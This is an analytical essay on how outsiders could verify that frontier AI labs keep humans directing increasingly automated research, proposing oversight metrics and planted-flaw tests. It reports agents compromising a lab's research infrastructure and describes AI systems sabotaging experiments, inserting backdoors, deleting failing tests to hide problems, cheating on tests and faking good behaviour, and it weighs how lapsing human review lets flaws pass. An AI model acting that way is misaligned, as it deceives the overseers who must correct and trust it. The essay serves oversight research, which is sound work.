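# Verifying from outside whether a frontier AI lab keeps humans in charge of its research

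## What it means for people to direct a lab's research

Humans direct AI research when they choose its goals, understand the work well enough to judge it, and can stop or change it. Whether they still do is in question at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs now give a large share of their own research to agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as code execution. This research automation can range from writing code to choosing experiments. The labs say that people remain in charge, but outsiders have few ways to check.

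OpenAI states the claim clearly in *Research acceleration* (2026), a public account of how its staff use agents. The company wrote on September 6 that people "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, delay or deploy a system. By then, according to OpenAI's own count, agents were doing about three workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

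The claim that people direct a lab's research can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, it is true as long as a person signs off on each large decision. Every company has executives who sign things, so hardly anything would make the claim false. On the strong reading, the people in charge must have their own reasons for preferring one line of work to another, know enough to notice a bad result, and be able to call a halt that takes effect. Only the strong reading is worth a regulator's time, but it is much harder to check because the choices that matter are scattered through the work.

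### One experiment, from idea to decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone at a lab suspects that a model would get better at fixing bugs if its training data contained fewer near-identical copies of the same code.

Before a research idea is tested, it has to be chosen over others that could use the same chips. AI agents can take part in this choice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If an agent writes and ranks a list of forty ideas and a researcher takes the top three, the researcher has made the choice, but from the agent's list.

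Next, somebody must design the trial, deciding what counts as a near-identical copy, how large a model to train, and which test of program-fixing to use. These choices determine what the result can show. Then somebody writes the code, the first step where agents became common. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes so much of the code at Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, that human review has become the bottleneck.

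Training runs can fail or go off course, and whoever monitors them has to intervene as problems arise, often by rule of thumb. An agent that restarts a troubled run overnight with a changed setting has made a small research decision that no person may ever review. Once the scores are in, someone has to work out whether the filtered data helped or the difference is noise. An agent can do this too, and can write the one-page summary that may be all a manager reads. The last step is deciding whether to use the filter in the next big training run, drop it, or test it further.

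OpenAI claims that people control the two ends of this chain, setting priorities among ideas and judging results. It has some evidence: when it sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Choosing between two experiments can take one sentence, while the code for either can take thousands of lines. Agents could therefore set many of the priorities even if planning made up almost none of their output.

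### Authority, understanding and the power to stop

Human direction has three conditions, and a lab can meet one of them while failing another.

Authority over goals means that people decide what the research is for and which questions get resources. A person with real authority sometimes turns down an agent's proposal. A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, since people also accept proposals because they are good. A checker would therefore want to know what happened to the proposals that staff disliked. The number of people who hold this authority also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves a lab with far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could end up with a handful of people who face few checks.

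Understanding is the hardest of the conditions to define, because nobody fully understands frontier models even when people do all the work. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the staff and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. A standard that required complete knowledge of the model would therefore fail every lab, including one with no agents. A fairer standard would require people to understand the research. In the example, the person who approves the filter should know enough to have a chance of catching a mistake: what the trial compared, why the comparison was fair, what result would have counted against the idea, and where the analysis is weakest.

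People who direct a lab's research must be able to stop it in practice, as people at OpenAI recently did with work on their most advanced systems. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which it ran training, then restored it under much tighter restrictions. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts.

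OpenAI itself described limits to the halt. Some research continued throughout. In August one model, GPT-6 Astra, came under further security restrictions, and within a week training on other models was using about 85 percent of the computing power that staff had freed by cutting back the Astra work. The total volume of such training therefore stayed much the same. The July shutdown also came only after somebody had noticed a problem, so the power to stop research is only as useful as the monitoring behind it. OpenAI's main monitoring tool is reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki reports that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

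In an ordinary organisation, a person can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. A research director may have full authority and a working off switch but not know whether an experiment was sound, while an engineer two levels down may see exactly what is wrong with it but have no say.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Researchers who study automation usually use the term "oversight." Chan and colleagues define an actor as having oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. The first element of this definition is the condition of understanding, and the second, "informed control," includes both authority over goals and the power to stop. It is useful to separate those two here because planning records bear on authority, while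 actual halts bear on the power to stop.

They then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, oversight achieved is how much it gets, and oversight capacity is how much the organisation could provide with its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is a subtraction:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Suppose a team used to produce 100 code changes a week that each needed a careful reading, and its members read 90 of them, leaving a gap of 10. Agents then raise the output to 1,000 such changes a week, and the staff give up most of their own programming to read 400. The lab can truthfully report that oversight achieved has more than quadrupled, even though the gap has grown from 10 to 600.

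The formula leaves out capacity because a lab may have excellent reviewers and monitoring software and still skip the review, either to save money or time or because someone is careless. An outsider who counts safety staff or lists monitoring tools learns only what the lab could do.

Automation narrows the oversight gap in some ways and widens it in others. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents can also take over routine work so that people have time to check results, although Chan and colleagues note that people may use that time to make models more capable instead. But agents produce more work than people can review, and their results may rest on unfamiliar mathematics or contain errors that people are bad at spotting. Researchers who stop writing code can lose the hands-on knowledge that made them good reviewers,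 and some may give an agent instructions and never supervise its work. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential and leaves less time to make it.

A remaining difficulty with the formula is that people disagree about how much oversight research needs, since oversight slows work down and costs money. A lab and a regulator could therefore agree on every fact about who reviewed what and still disagree about whether a gap exists. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by tracking changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level.

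### How much of a task the AI does

Judging how far a lab has automated its research requires a list of the tasks involved. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, supplies a first version. O\*NET is the standard American catalogue of what people do in about 1,000 jobs, but its entry for computer scientists is too vague to use here, with tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop computer solutions. The paper instead divides a frontier lab's work into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It breaks these into more than sixty tasks and gives each an automation level from 0 to 5.

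The table condenses Epoch AI's description of each level. The examples in the right-hand column apply each level to the same task, the analysis of the duplicate-code experiment. They are illustrations, not Epoch AI's ratings.

| Level | What the AI does | The same analysis at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | The researcher plots and interprets the scores alone. |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups or polishing, without changing how the work goes | The researcher asks a model which statistical test fits, then does the analysis. |
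| 2 | Assists with parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent writes the plotting code, and the researcher checks the code and every chart. |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls | An agent compares the runs as instructed, and the researcher decides which differences matter. |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks whether the filter helped. An agent picks the comparisons, runs them and writes up the finding, which the researcher approves. |
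| 5 | Works alone from start to finish, with little or no human involvement | An agent analyses the results as they arrive and hands its finding to the agents that plan the next experiment. |

At level 4, a person can approve work without understanding it. Epoch AI's wording for level 2 has the person review everything, while its wording for level 4 has the person supervise, correct course and approve, but does not specify how closely. Two researchers might receive the same write-up from an agent. One reruns the main comparison, reads a dozen programs that the model failed to fix, and sends the analysis back because the test set overlapped with the training data. The other reads the summary, finds it plausible and clicks "approve". Both have done a level 4 task, and if the first had found nothing wrong, the lab's records of the two reviews might well look identical. The second researcher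 has given nominal approval, which is formal sign-off on AI work that the person does not understand or does not examine.

A high level of automation does not prove that people have lost control, however. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that people need not be involved in every task if they can intervene at enough points in the whole process and companies invest in human understanding and in control of AI. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that can be specified as a task, and people to keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work in between. This seems right, and it makes an average across sixty tasks a poor measure of who is in charge. A lab could hand over all its plotting and debugging at level 5 without losing any control that matters here, but one careless approval of the decision to scale up a training method would matter much more. Epoch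 AI tried to list such decisions in finer detail because they call for research "taste" and experts disagree about how soon AI will have it.

The scale's makers admit that its ratings are subjective. They also admit that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research, and a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

### Why outsiders see so little

Much of the relevant activity happens before there is a product to examine. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model internally, often before releasing it to the public and sometimes without ever releasing it. The agents that do a lab's research may therefore run on a model that no outsider has tried, and tests of the public version can understate what those agents do.

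The finished model doesn't show whether people directed the research either. If the duplicate-code filter goes into the next training run, the resulting model will be the same whether a person or an agent thought of it. Performance tests can't show the difference either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires direct evidence from within the companies.

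The direct evidence consists of agent logs, code, review comments and planning documents, which labs guard because a competitor could learn from them. Labs may withhold this evidence from the public even when they show it to an outside inspector. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers to take the conclusions on trust.

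*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the information available to outsiders as patchy and almost fully dependent on voluntary releases by the companies. It also finds that the early transparency laws do not focus on signs of research automation. The labs do not dispute the general picture. The description of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." In it, the company proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes.

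### Who wants to know, and what

Regulators need facts they can base rules on. Chan and colleagues list some of the choices regulators face: what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and at what level of automation stricter duties should begin. The facts must be comparable between companies, but they can stay confidential. Narayanan would aim regulation at the closed loop in which AI systems improve themselves with no human bottleneck, which he considers a more tractable target than computing power. A regulator who took this advice would need to be able to distinguish a closed loop from one in which people still intervene.

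Rival labs have a narrower interest. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for several labs in several countries to slow or pause together, and argues that one lab pausing alone would merely change who leads. A company in that position wants to know whether its competitors' agents have really stopped, and it will want evidence that is hard to fake because those competitors gain by cheating. But each lab wants to keep its logs and code from its rivals most of all, so rivals will probably have to rely on a go-between or on evidence that doesn't reveal their methods.

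Members of the public cannot read agent logs and should not have to. OpenAI says that people everywhere need to understand where frontier AI is heading to have a meaningful voice in it. For that, they need someone with no stake in the answer to tell them plainly whether people are in charge of a lab's research, and they need some idea of who those people are.

### Three ways the claim could be false

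A lab's statement that people direct its research could mislead in three different ways, and a check that catches one may not catch the others.

Human approval can drift into a formality without anyone being dishonest. The agents' work is usually good and there is more of it every month, so reviewers who once read everything begin to skim, and then to approve whatever passes the automatic tests. No one decides that people should stop directing the research. Executives still say and believe that people are in charge, and the approval records stay complete. This drift is the most likely of the three because it requires only time pressure and a run of good results, and Anthropic's review bottleneck is the kind of pressure that produces it. It is also the one that the lab may fail to notice, so even a sincere answer from the lab can't establish whether people still direct its research.

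A lab can mislead outsiders with true statements by reporting selectively. It can publish the share of decisions that people approve but omit how long they took, or report only on the teams where people are most involved. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 may be a mild example. It said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but had not yet doubled its speed. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, since it agreed with the central estimate, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. But a reader who saw only that statement would have thought the company further from a doubling than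 a reader who saw both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

A concealed automated project is the most serious case and the most speculative. The lab would run its declared research under proper human direction while agents chose, ran and judged the experiments in a second, hidden programme. Every figure about the declared research could be accurate, and the staff an inspector questioned would understand their work. No public evidence shows that any lab has done this. It is worth planning for because automation makes secrets easier to keep. A research programme that once needed hundreds of people, any of whom might talk, could need only a few. It would still need many chips, the electricity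 to run them and somebody to approve the bill, so inspectors are more likely to find traces of it by checking these than by asking researchers to explain their work.

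## Measurements that could show who directs the research

A lab's approval records stay complete even when approval has gradually become a formality, so detecting the change requires other measurements. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking research automation and its effects. Labs would have to collect most of them, because only they hold the records, though outsiders could estimate a few. The data come from experiments on AI systems, staff surveys, records of the research as it happens, and facts about how the company is organised.

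| Group | Metric | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. Research evaluations | How well AI does research tasks, such as replicating papers or picking ideas to test |
| | 2. Team comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks |
| | 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often the lab's oversight catches an AI that testers have told to sabotage research |
| | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies such as cheating on tests or faking good behaviour |
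| | 5. Compute efficiency | How much less computing power a given level of performance needs each year |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views | How researchers use AI and how much faster they think it makes them |
| | 7. High-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to each major decision |
| Operational records | 8. Researcher time | How researchers divide their hours, including time spent checking AI work |
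| | 9. Oversight retrospectives | How much AI-written work proves defective, and how closely people had checked it |
| | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine the research |
| Organisational data | 11. Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance |
| | 12. Compute distribution | Which activities use the computing power |
| | 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending |
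| | 14. Permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval |

Labs already publish many research evaluations because good scores help them sell models and recruit staff. But performance tests cannot show who directs the research. Six of the other metrics are more directly relevant to that question.

### What AI decides, and what it may do

The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring who is in charge. A lab would first list the decisions it considers high-stakes, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or deploying a model. For each decision, the people responsible would tick what AI had done: generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged, or raised a concern that altered the outcome. They would also rate how crucial the AI had been and describe how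 they had overseen it. Chan and colleagues suggest adding these questions to the sign-off forms that labs already use for big decisions.

The question about options is especially useful because it would reveal when a researcher had picked three ideas from an agent's list of forty. But respondents have reputations to protect and may understate how much they relied on AI, and some may not know how much they did. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes research in which people kept their authority while each decision came to depend on more agent work than one person could inspect closely, and warns that they may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". A manager in that position could answer sincerely and still be wrong. For staff surveys about productivity, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording how long people take over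 each question, as a sign of how much thought they gave it. This small safeguard would work here too. The completed surveys would be highly sensitive, since they would reveal a lab's strategy and how it makes decisions.

Permission lists supplement the survey of practice with a record of policy. For each kind of action, such as changing production code or starting a training run, the lab writes down whether an agent may act alone or needs a person's review, and notes important exceptions. This takes little extra work, because a lab that uses agents has to settle their permissions anyway. However, a list that requires human review doesn't ensure careful oversight, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve actions with little scrutiny. More detailed lists are also more sensitive. A statement that agents cannot change production code on their own reveals little, but a full list could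 show an attacker where the controls are weak.

Suppose the list reserves every large training run for human approval, and the survey finds that managers accepted the agents' recommendation unchanged in 19 out of 20 launches. The lab is still following its rule, but whether people still have authority over the goals depends on why the managers agreed, which neither the list nor the survey can show.

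### How many people there are, and what they do all day

To measure how researchers spend their time, a lab would install software that sorts what is on each person's screen into categories: writing code, designing experiments, reading papers, directing agents, and reviewing what agents produce. It would report the average and median share of time for each category. A large shift from doing research to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation, and the time spent on review would show how much oversight people are attempting.

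Software cannot detect whether someone is concentrating, though, or record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the walk home. A company reorganisation can also change how people spend their time without any change in automation. Employees may well object to the surveillance, but broad averages reveal little to competitors, so Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity as low to moderate. They suggest that outside groups such as nonprofits build the software, which could make one lab's figures easier to compare with another's.

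Headcount is simpler to measure, because the personnel department already knows how many researchers each team has and how senior they are. The metric also includes the spread of their performance, which the lab could estimate from salaries, computing budgets or goals met. Fewer researchers can mean fewer people able to oversee the work, and a widening spread may mean that a few people now get far more out of AI than their colleagues do. Data on salaries and goals is fairly sensitive, but outsiders can estimate the basic headcount figures from LinkedIn.

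A steady headcount is weak evidence that humans still direct the research. As long as progress is limited by some task that only humans can do, people who can do it become more valuable, so a lab might keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needs them. CSET similarly argues that if automation moves quickly, AI may sideline researchers before hiring and firing patterns change. A fall in headcount, meanwhile, may only reflect a bad year for funding.

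### Flaws and sabotage

For an oversight retrospective, a lab takes a random sample of its agents' work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. It records whether a person reviewed each item, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It also records how serious any defects were and whether they were found during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. Chan and colleagues say that this tracks the oversight gap directly. It would also take more effort than the other oversight metrics they want companies to use.

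The number of defects a lab reports depends on what it counts as a defect. A crash is easy to classify, but researchers can disagree for years about whether a conclusion was sound. "Human review" is just as loosely defined, and might mean a glance at one lab and a detailed audit at another. A lab can also report fewer defects by looking less hard for them, and checks designed to catch human mistakes may miss those that agents make. The results are moderately to highly sensitive because they could expose poor quality control.

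Subversion incidents are cases in live research where an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, hide misbehaviour, manipulate a test result or insert a backdoor (a hidden way into software). For each incident, the lab would log the model, the task, how much autonomy the agent had, how the attempt was discovered and how much damage it could have done. The lab would also have to judge the agent's motive, or something like it, because an agent that deletes a failing test may be covering up a problem or may have misread its instructions.

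A lab's incident count includes only the incidents it detects. A lab with poor monitoring could therefore report no incidents in a year, while a competitor that had just installed a better monitor reported a dozen. The more careful lab would look worse, which is one reason for labs not to publish the figures. Incident reports could also damage customers' confidence and reveal specific vulnerabilities.

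### A team that approves everything

Imagine a team of five reviewers who each spend ten hours a week checking code changes that agents propose. No change goes in without a reviewer's approval. In January the agents propose 100 changes a week, or 20 per reviewer. By December they propose 1,000 a week, or 200 per reviewer. The team, its hours and its rule are the same as before, and 100 percent of accepted changes still carry a person's approval. The time available for each one is:

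minutes per change = weekly review hours × 60 ÷ changes per reviewer

January: 10 × 60 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes

December: 10 × 60 ÷ 200 = 3 minutes

If a typical change is 200 lines long, a reviewer in December must read more than one line a second, without pausing to consider what the change is for. Spending half an hour on each change again would take the reviewer 100 hours a week.

Suppose also that 5% of proposed changes have a serious flaw, and that reviewers catch 80% of these flaws when they have half an hour per change but 20% when they have three minutes. They send back the flawed changes they catch and approve them once an agent has fixed them. In January, five flaws arrive each week and one gets through, while in December, 50 arrive each week and 40 get through. The table shows how this would affect the six metrics.

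| Metric | January | December | Would it reveal the drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | A person must approve every change | The same | No |
| High-stakes decisions | Routine code changes fall outside the survey | The same | No |
| Headcount | Five reviewers | Five reviewers | No |
| Researcher time | Ten hours of review each | Ten hours of review each | Only if someone divides it by the number of changes |
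| Subversion incidents | Attempts that people or monitors catch | Perhaps fewer, because people catch less | No, and it could falsely reassure |
| Oversight retrospectives | 1 percent of accepted changes seriously flawed | 4 percent | Yes, once the flaws come to light |

Time records can even show oversight increasing when each change is getting less review. Suppose agents took over the reviewers' own programming, and each reviewer's time on review doubled to 20 hours a week while the number of changes grew tenfold. A chart of researcher time would show twice as much oversight, although the time spent on each change would have fallen from thirty minutes to six. The hours mean very little without the number of changes per reviewer, which is not one of the fourteen metrics but is easy for a lab to count.

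An average review time of three minutes per change is not always too short. The team might use software to pick out the 20 riskiest of each reviewer's 200 changes, spend half an hour on each of those, and approve the other 180 without review. The average would still be three minutes, but people would be reading the changes that mattered most, provided the software ranked them correctly. An accurate record would report review time by level of risk and no longer describe the other 180 approvals as human review.

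Open-source AI projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared code changes from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with changes from late 2025 to mid-2026. Where they detected no AI use, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed held steady at about 80 percent, so the review rate alone would not have shown that reviewers were commenting less. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46 percent of the early-2024 rate by June 2026, and on changes with detectable AI use they fell to 36 percent.

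Review comments are a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them and an automated reviewer may now make the remarks that people used to make. Open-source projects also differ from a lab's private research. Still, the study shows that the review rate can hold steady while reviewers write far less, so a lab's review rate alone is not enough evidence of human attention.

### Reading the metrics together, and who sees them

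Chan and colleagues want the metrics read together because almost any one of them could change for an innocent reason. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions may mean that the tools have improved, and more recorded defects may mean that the lab has started looking harder. If both rise at once, these explanations are less reassuring, because the lab may be relying on AI for high-stakes decisions while the AI's work is getting worse. Similarly, the invented team's review hours are informative only when compared with its volume of work.

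Combining measurements helps less when a lab wants to appear to keep humans in charge, because it could skew several of its own figures in the same direction. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent groups corroborate the results, or that labs hire outsiders to run the surveys using a standard method.

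They also accept that some results are too sensitive to publish, and recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting. They name four promising candidates for such reporting: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. Governments might receive these as industry-wide totals. CSET describes a similar two-tier arrangement, in which companies give governments detailed information and the public a more general account.

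These four measures are a reasonable guide to how far automation has gone and whether AI systems are misbehaving. But a government that received only these four would miss what happened to the invented team. The decision survey would leave out the team's routine changes, the incident count might fall, and the two spending metrics would show more automation without measuring review. At a minimum, the government would also need the retrospectives or the number of changes per hour of review. Industry-wide totals would be even less informative, because combining a careless lab's figures with those of careful labs could hide the problem.

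Some of the fourteen metrics are starting to appear in reporting templates. The guide by Delaney and colleagues for company risk reports includes compute efficiency, comparisons between human and AI teams, and researcher headcount and performance. These are useful evidence of what AI contributes to research, but weaker evidence of whether anyone is checking its work.

### How much automation is too much?

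Even if a lab published all fourteen metrics, a regulator would still face the question that Bodkin and colleagues ask: "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" They report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of its published metrics would trigger limits. They propose some measures of human attention but concede that these have no clear threshold either, which is part of their case for examining staff directly through comprehension audits.

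*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) presents two thresholds and four policy recommendations from an expert workshop. It also discusses an earlier call by international scientists for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The invented team would probably pass the approval part of that rule because a human explicitly approves every change, even though each approval follows only three minutes' thought.

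Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found researchers divided over such red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including eleven current or former researchers at frontier labs. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so the doubts about red lines did not come mainly from people unconcerned about that risk.

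One participant, a forecaster at a nonprofit, explained why limits are hard to specify: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. For example, a lab could obey a rule that a person must sign off every training run by approving runs without thinking. Requiring people to remain in meaningful control would address the danger more directly, but two inspectors could disagree about whether a lab had broken that rule. Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried that a limit could block useful work if it came too early and be useless if it came too late. Almost all the participants favoured some kind of transparency measure, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

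The reasons participants gave deserve more weight than the number who held each view. Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and they used an AI model to classify participants' positions on questions such as this. The interviews also took place before agents at a frontier lab were doing several days' work for each human workday. Some participants who thought limits premature in 2025 might answer differently now.

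A deeper problem, which CSET found at a closed workshop in July 2025, is that people who disagree about how far AI research will be automated can readily explain evidence that seems to favour the other side. The workshop brought together people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards highly automated research or slower progress that would level off. If current models struggled with a task, the first group could blame poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. If AI automated more tasks, the second group could reply that these had been the easy ones.

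Suppose that the metrics showed AI doing 95 percent of a lab's research work. One observer might expect AI to take over the last 5 percent within months, after which progress would accelerate sharply. Another might invoke Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI did its 95 percent instantly and people did the remainder at their old speed, the whole process would run at most 20 times faster, because 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Given the same measurement, the first observer would think a threshold at 95 percent was too late, and the second would think it was arbitrary. The workshop's participants still thought that collecting better data would be highly valuable, even if it could not settle their argument.

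These are good objections to a threshold for automation, but they have much less force against a threshold for oversight. We can tell that a reviewer has missed a planted backdoor without a theory of how fast AI will progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing group Apollo Research, proposes measuring such failures. A lab would plant flaws in its agents' work and report how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It would also slip flawed proposals into major decisions and count how often people overrode them. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images.

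In the invented team, planted flaws would expose the problem in the first week of testing, without waiting for real flaws to cause trouble. This matters because most of the fourteen metrics describe automation that has already happened. Oversight red-teaming is the metric closest to a planted-flaw test, but Bodkin and colleagues read it as mainly testing automated oversight systems. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who work behind those systems.

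A regulator could also use a threshold to trigger an inspection instead of a ban. For example, if review time per change halved within six months, an outside assessor could sample recent approvals to find out why. A false alarm would then take up some staff time rather than halt a research programme, so the exact threshold would matter less. This approach fits what many of the sceptics in the interviews wanted, visibility and room to adapt. Any legal requirements would still need to avoid being too strict. CSET warns that strict disclosure rules could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally, and make it harder to change what they report as understanding improves.

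Somebody would still have to decide how many missed flaws are acceptable, and reviewers who suspect a test are likely to be more careful than usual, so the results would probably make the lab look better than it is. Planted flaws also work better for testing some decisions than others. A tester can hide a backdoor in a code change, or justify a training run with an analysis that contains a known mistake, and both cases have a right answer. A bad research agenda is much harder to plant, because experts disagree about which agendas are bad. A regulator checking who chooses the goals would have to rely on the decision survey and on a list of decisions that the lab promises to reserve for people, and both depend heavily on the lab's own account of itself.

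## What labs publish about their own automation

OpenAI and Anthropic published the two fullest accounts of their own research automation within eleven days of each other in September 2026. Each company chose what to count and counted it itself, but an outsider can still learn a good deal from the figures and from how the companies produced them.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August. OpenAI added up the hours that its research organisation's agents ran, including subagents launched by other agents, and converted the total into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the equivalent as 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. Three agents running for a little over eight hours would reach that total, whether they fixed a serious bug or spent the whole day on a dead end,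 so the figure does not show that agents do three quarters of the research. It does show that agent use grew quickly, since the agents' total running time was still below the human staff's working time until June.

OpenAI also reported what its researchers' use of agents would cost an outside customer at list prices. The median researcher's use rose from modest amounts in January to more than $600 a day by mid-August. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

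The gap between the median and the heaviest users matters more for human direction than either number. If the amount of work to check grows in proportion to spending, and the median researcher needs two hours a day to check it properly, someone at the 90th percentile would need more than 23 hours. Heavy users may have agents check other agents, or give them long jobs with little to read at the end. Either way, an inspector should visit these users first, and an average for the whole organisation would obscure their usage.

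OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though it notes that its computing power had grown too. It says researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, and it surely does. But when a researcher explains a broken experiment to a colleague, the colleague learns what the experiment was for and may ask an awkward question about it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report, an employee described each favour that staff now ask of Claude instead of one another as "a lost bid for human collaboration." Neither company has a figure for how many problems staff used to catch in those conversations.

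### How often people step in

OpenAI's most useful evidence about human direction is its count of how often people intervened in agents' work. An AI classifier reviewed records of agent sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI kept only the tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the most recent six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

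This is better evidence than a rule requiring human approval, because it records what people did. On a task of that length, researchers were often still following the work closely enough to correct it. The same evidence also means that nobody stepped in for a large minority of the successes, possibly almost half.

An intervention count does not show what kind of help the agent needed. A researcher might notice that an agent has tested the duplicate-code filter on problems that were also in the training data, or merely supply a missing file path. Both would count as interventions, but only the first involves judgement about the research. The restriction to tasks with a clear outcome, such as whether a program runs, also leaves out much of the work where direction matters most. It may take a year to learn whether a research idea was worth the computing power it used.

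A trend in interventions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's June report says the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year, which could be because the agents improved or because reviewers got tired. Anthropic's measure of success doesn't fully separate the two. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and counts it as successful only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. If the user and the judge both miss a subtle error, the user's inattention raises the agent's score. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. Inattention is unlikely to explain most of that rise, but it could explain some, and re-examining a random sample of "successful" sessions would show how much.

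OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of agents' output, but also that this output grew in every category of research activity between January and August. Agents could therefore be doing a larger part of the planning than they did in January, even though planning is a small share of what they produce.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's index rates work on Epoch AI's automation levels instead of timing agents. Anthropic's main finding was that by August 2026 Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (level 4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5, full autonomy. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company will publish these measures regularly.

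The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the index. The company sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped these into a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff and agents carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

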